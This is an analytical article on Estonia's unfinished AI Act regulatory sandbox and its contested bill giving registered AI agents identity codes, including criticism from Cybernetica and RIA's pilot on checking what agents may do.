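Estonia must have a working regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, but in early December 2026 it still had no authority that could run one. Its plan for AI agents has moved much faster. The prime minister backed the idea of an official identity for agents in June 2026, and the cabinet approved a bill for it in November. The AI Act requires the sandbox, while the agent identity is Estonia's own initiative.

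### How a sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a company or public body develops and tests an AI system under an authority's guidance before putting it on the market. This is most useful when the developer can't tell what the law requires of a new product. Article 57 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and Article 58 adds conditions on access. The Estonian start-up that wants to sell a recruitment chatbot built on Gemini would go through the sandbox roughly as follows.

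The start-up applies to the authority, which has three months to decide. If the authority accepts, they agree on a written plan that sets the project's aims, methods, conditions and timeframe. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from any exceptional costs.

The start-up then builds and tests the chatbot for a limited period. It might run the chatbot on old job applications and compare how the chatbot ranks men and women with the same experience. The authority helps the start-up look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the remedies work. The plan may also allow tests on real applicants. Because the chatbot processes personal data, AKI would have to be involved even if another body ran the sandbox. If the tests reveal a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can suspend the tests or end the project.

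Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and what both sides learned. The start-up must still complete any conformity assessment the Act requires, but it can use the report as evidence. Supervisors and certifiers must take the report into account favourably, which should save time.

The start-up cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on it. The start-up would still have to compensate anyone it harmed.

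The protection in Article 57 covers administrative fines, but Estonia uses misdemeanour fines instead. The implementing law should therefore state that the protection extends to them. Otherwise, a start-up might have to persuade a county court to interpret the EU rule broadly.

### Will Estonia have a sandbox in time?

The AI omnibus moved the deadline for the sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A member state can set up its own sandbox, run one jointly with other states, or join an existing one if it covers the state's own developers equally well. Joining a neighbour's sandbox might suit a country as small as Estonia, but Estonian firms would still need advice from someone who knows Estonian employment or data protection law.

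It is unclear which of these options Estonia will choose. In its position on the omnibus, which the cabinet approved in February 2026, the government called sandboxes and testing in real conditions important, but named no operator, pilot projects or budget for an Estonian sandbox. Riigikantselei was more specific about the EU sandbox that the European Commission's *Tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett* (2025), the original omnibus proposal, would create at the AI Office. Estonia supported it on condition that it added to the national sandboxes, for instance by testing cross-border systems, and did not duplicate them. The government also warned the EU not to regulate such testing too heavily, hold back innovation or put fundamental rights at risk.

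This is a sensible position, but it assumes that there are national sandboxes to add to. A sandbox at the AI Office would mostly suit systems that the office supervises. The recruitment start-up built its chatbot on another company's model, so it would answer to an Estonian authority and need a sandbox that Estonia runs or has joined.

If Estonia appoints the authority only after the March 2027 election, it will have less than five months to hire staff, write the application rules and open the sandbox. If the sandbox opens on the last permitted day, firms will have four months to use it before the high-risk rules for recruitment, schools and credit scoring begin to apply.

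Once those rules apply, the lack of an authority will also block the main alternative to a sandbox, which is testing in real conditions. The AI Act allows developers of most Annex III systems to do this, but the market surveillance authority must approve the test plan.

### Grants and test sites are not sandboxes

Other government support for AI, such as grants for adopting it, is easy to confuse with a sandbox. A logistics firm that used a grant to buy CV-sorting software would not receive guidance from a supervisor, an exit report or protection from fines. It could apply for both a grant and a place in a sandbox, but getting one would not entitle it to the other.

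In June 2026 the government's AI advisory board, Eesti.ai, discussed a proposal for Merepesa, an area in the Gulf of Finland and the wider Baltic Sea where developers could test drones in the air, on the water and underwater. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains that open-sea trials are currently slow, expensive and bureaucratic, partly because the conditions for using test facilities are unclear. Merepesa would solve this problem for drone makers, but it would become an AI Act sandbox only if a competent authority supervised the tests under an agreed plan.

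### From AI identities to an agent code

An AI agent is software that can plan the steps of a task and use other systems to complete it. For instance, it might compare mobile phone plans and order the cheapest. At the same meeting on 17 June, the Eesti.ai board agreed that Estonia should create digital identities for such agents, which it called "AI ID codes". Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who had initiated the board, backed the proposal.

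Under Estonia's plan, an AI agent would act for a person, company or organisation with limited powers that others could verify and audit. Its user could limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount. According to the Government of Estonia, people would then not have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications then gave other public bodies only 12 days to comment on its bill, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (19 October 2026). By that date, practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the bill, while the other ministries had said nothing about it.

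No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery, also known as the Government Office, was the only government body that did, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR. This is weak evidence of wider support, because the Government Office works for the prime minister, who had backed the idea from the start. The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, which governs access to public information and the state's databases.

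The economy ministry had meanwhile made the plan much smaller. It first wanted to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several agents allowed per person. By late October, the plan allowed only individuals to register, and only one agent each. The government would see how this worked before going further. These limits reduce the harm from mistakes, but they also rule out many of the uses the board had in mind. An accounting firm could not register an agent that files its clients' reports, and a person with one agent for email and another for shopping would have to choose between them.

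### What a check would reveal

Suppose Mari, who lives in Pärnu, registers an agent and asks it to apply for a parking permit. She receives an additional code for the agent, and a shared register links this code to her. When the application arrives, the city government can look up the code and see that the agent filled in the form on Mari's behalf.

The city would not necessarily learn what Mari had allowed the agent to do. She may have wanted only a draft, or authorised the agent to submit the form but not to pay. Teige, who covers the Nordic and Baltic countries in a newsletter, thinks it is harder to establish who authorised an action than to recognise that an AI carried it out. The June plan addressed this by limiting agents' powers, while the autumn plan was mainly about identification.

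It is also less clear how a private company would use the register. The October description mentions checks by authorities, while Teige says the aim is to let online services recognise agents. An online shop would learn little from the code unless it could look it up.

The code would not show that an agent complies with the AI Act either. Registration identifies the person behind the agent, while the Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. If Mari's agent turned out to be unsafe, its maker would have the same duties whether or not Mari had registered it.

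### The critics and the minister

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments to the economy ministry, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as it stood. It advised the other ministries not to approve it.

Cybernetica's main objection is about security. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID that Estonians use to identify themselves online. If a user gave broad authority to an agent with weaker protection, the security of the whole system could fall, because an attacker could take over the agent instead of having to defeat the user's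 ID card.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents their own identities. This answers part of the objection, since a code that gives an agent no new powers can't be used to sign a contract. But the plan she described is much narrower than the one the government announced in June, when it said Estonia would be the first country with official digital identities for AI agents. People who want to use agents also still have no secure way to give them limited authority, which is the problem Ansper described.

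Vahtras also argued that agents need state regulation because people already give them credit card details, for example to buy flights and choose seats. The risk is real, but the code would do little to reduce it, because a registered agent could leak a user's card number as easily as an unregistered one.

The code seems unlikely to achieve even its narrower aim. The draft would let people register an agent, but those who don't could presumably carry on as before, and fraudsters would have the least reason to register. If Mari gave an agent the passwords, a website would see an ordinary login. The website could recognize an agent that had a code, but it couldn't assume that a visitor without one was human.

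Lepasepp and Paavle (2026), two lawyers from the law firm Sorainen, were more positive. In *Advokaadid*, the day before the cabinet's decision, they called the code a bold step, but added that a real breakthrough would also require Estonia to settle how agents authenticate themselves, what they are authorised to do and who is liable for them. The plan's supporters and critics therefore largely agree on what is missing, but disagree on whether Estonia should introduce the code before these issues are settled.

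The government's stated aims are broader than Vahtras's reply suggests. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code is meant to separate human actions from those of agents and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. A register can provide that link, but safety and control depend on technology and rules that Estonia is still developing separately. Some critics dismissed the plan as a PR stunt, which seems too harsh, because a reliable link between agent and person would be useful once that technology and those rules exist.

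### The work on agents' authority

The Information System Authority (Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet, RIA), which runs much of the state's shared digital infrastructure, is working on a way for public agencies to check whom an AI agent represents and what it may do. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the €1 million project, which runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with money from the Government Office's innovation fund and the EU. The Eesti.ai identity initiative covers how users grant agents that authority.

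RIA distinguishes between reading information, taking an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not automatically include the others. In the parking example, the city might let Mari's agent look up the car's registration and fill in the form, but ask Mari to confirm the application. Mari should also be able to withdraw the agent's permissions, and it should be possible to trace what the agent did and under whose authority.

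RIA plans to test a complete service process with an agent, including the permission checks and the record of what the agent did. The test could produce better evidence than the debate over the bill has so far. In October 2026 the project was still at an early stage, and RIA had not yet set a date for its market consultation. The pilot involves supervised testing of AI, but RIA does not present it as an AI Act sandbox, so it would not by itself meet the August 2027 sandbox deadline.

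### Who would supervise the register?

It is not yet clear who would supervise the agent register. AKI is the most likely supervisor of its data, because it already enforces data protection law and the Public Information Act. RIA would be an obvious choice to supervise its technical security. Neither role would make the authority responsible for how an agent behaves. If Mari's agent ordered the wrong permit, AKI could examine whether the register held accurate data about Mari, but not whether the agent had followed instructions.

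In November, the government also approved a second bill to amend the Public Information Act. It would expand the data tracker, a service that shows people which state bodies have looked at their data, from 22 databases to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Unlike the agent code, which would help the state identify the software people use, the tracker helps people monitor the state.

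The agent code bill will lapse unless the Riigikogu passes it before the March 2027 election. If it passes, people may be able to register agents long before RIA's project ends in April 2028, and so before public services have a tested way to check what those agents are allowed to do.
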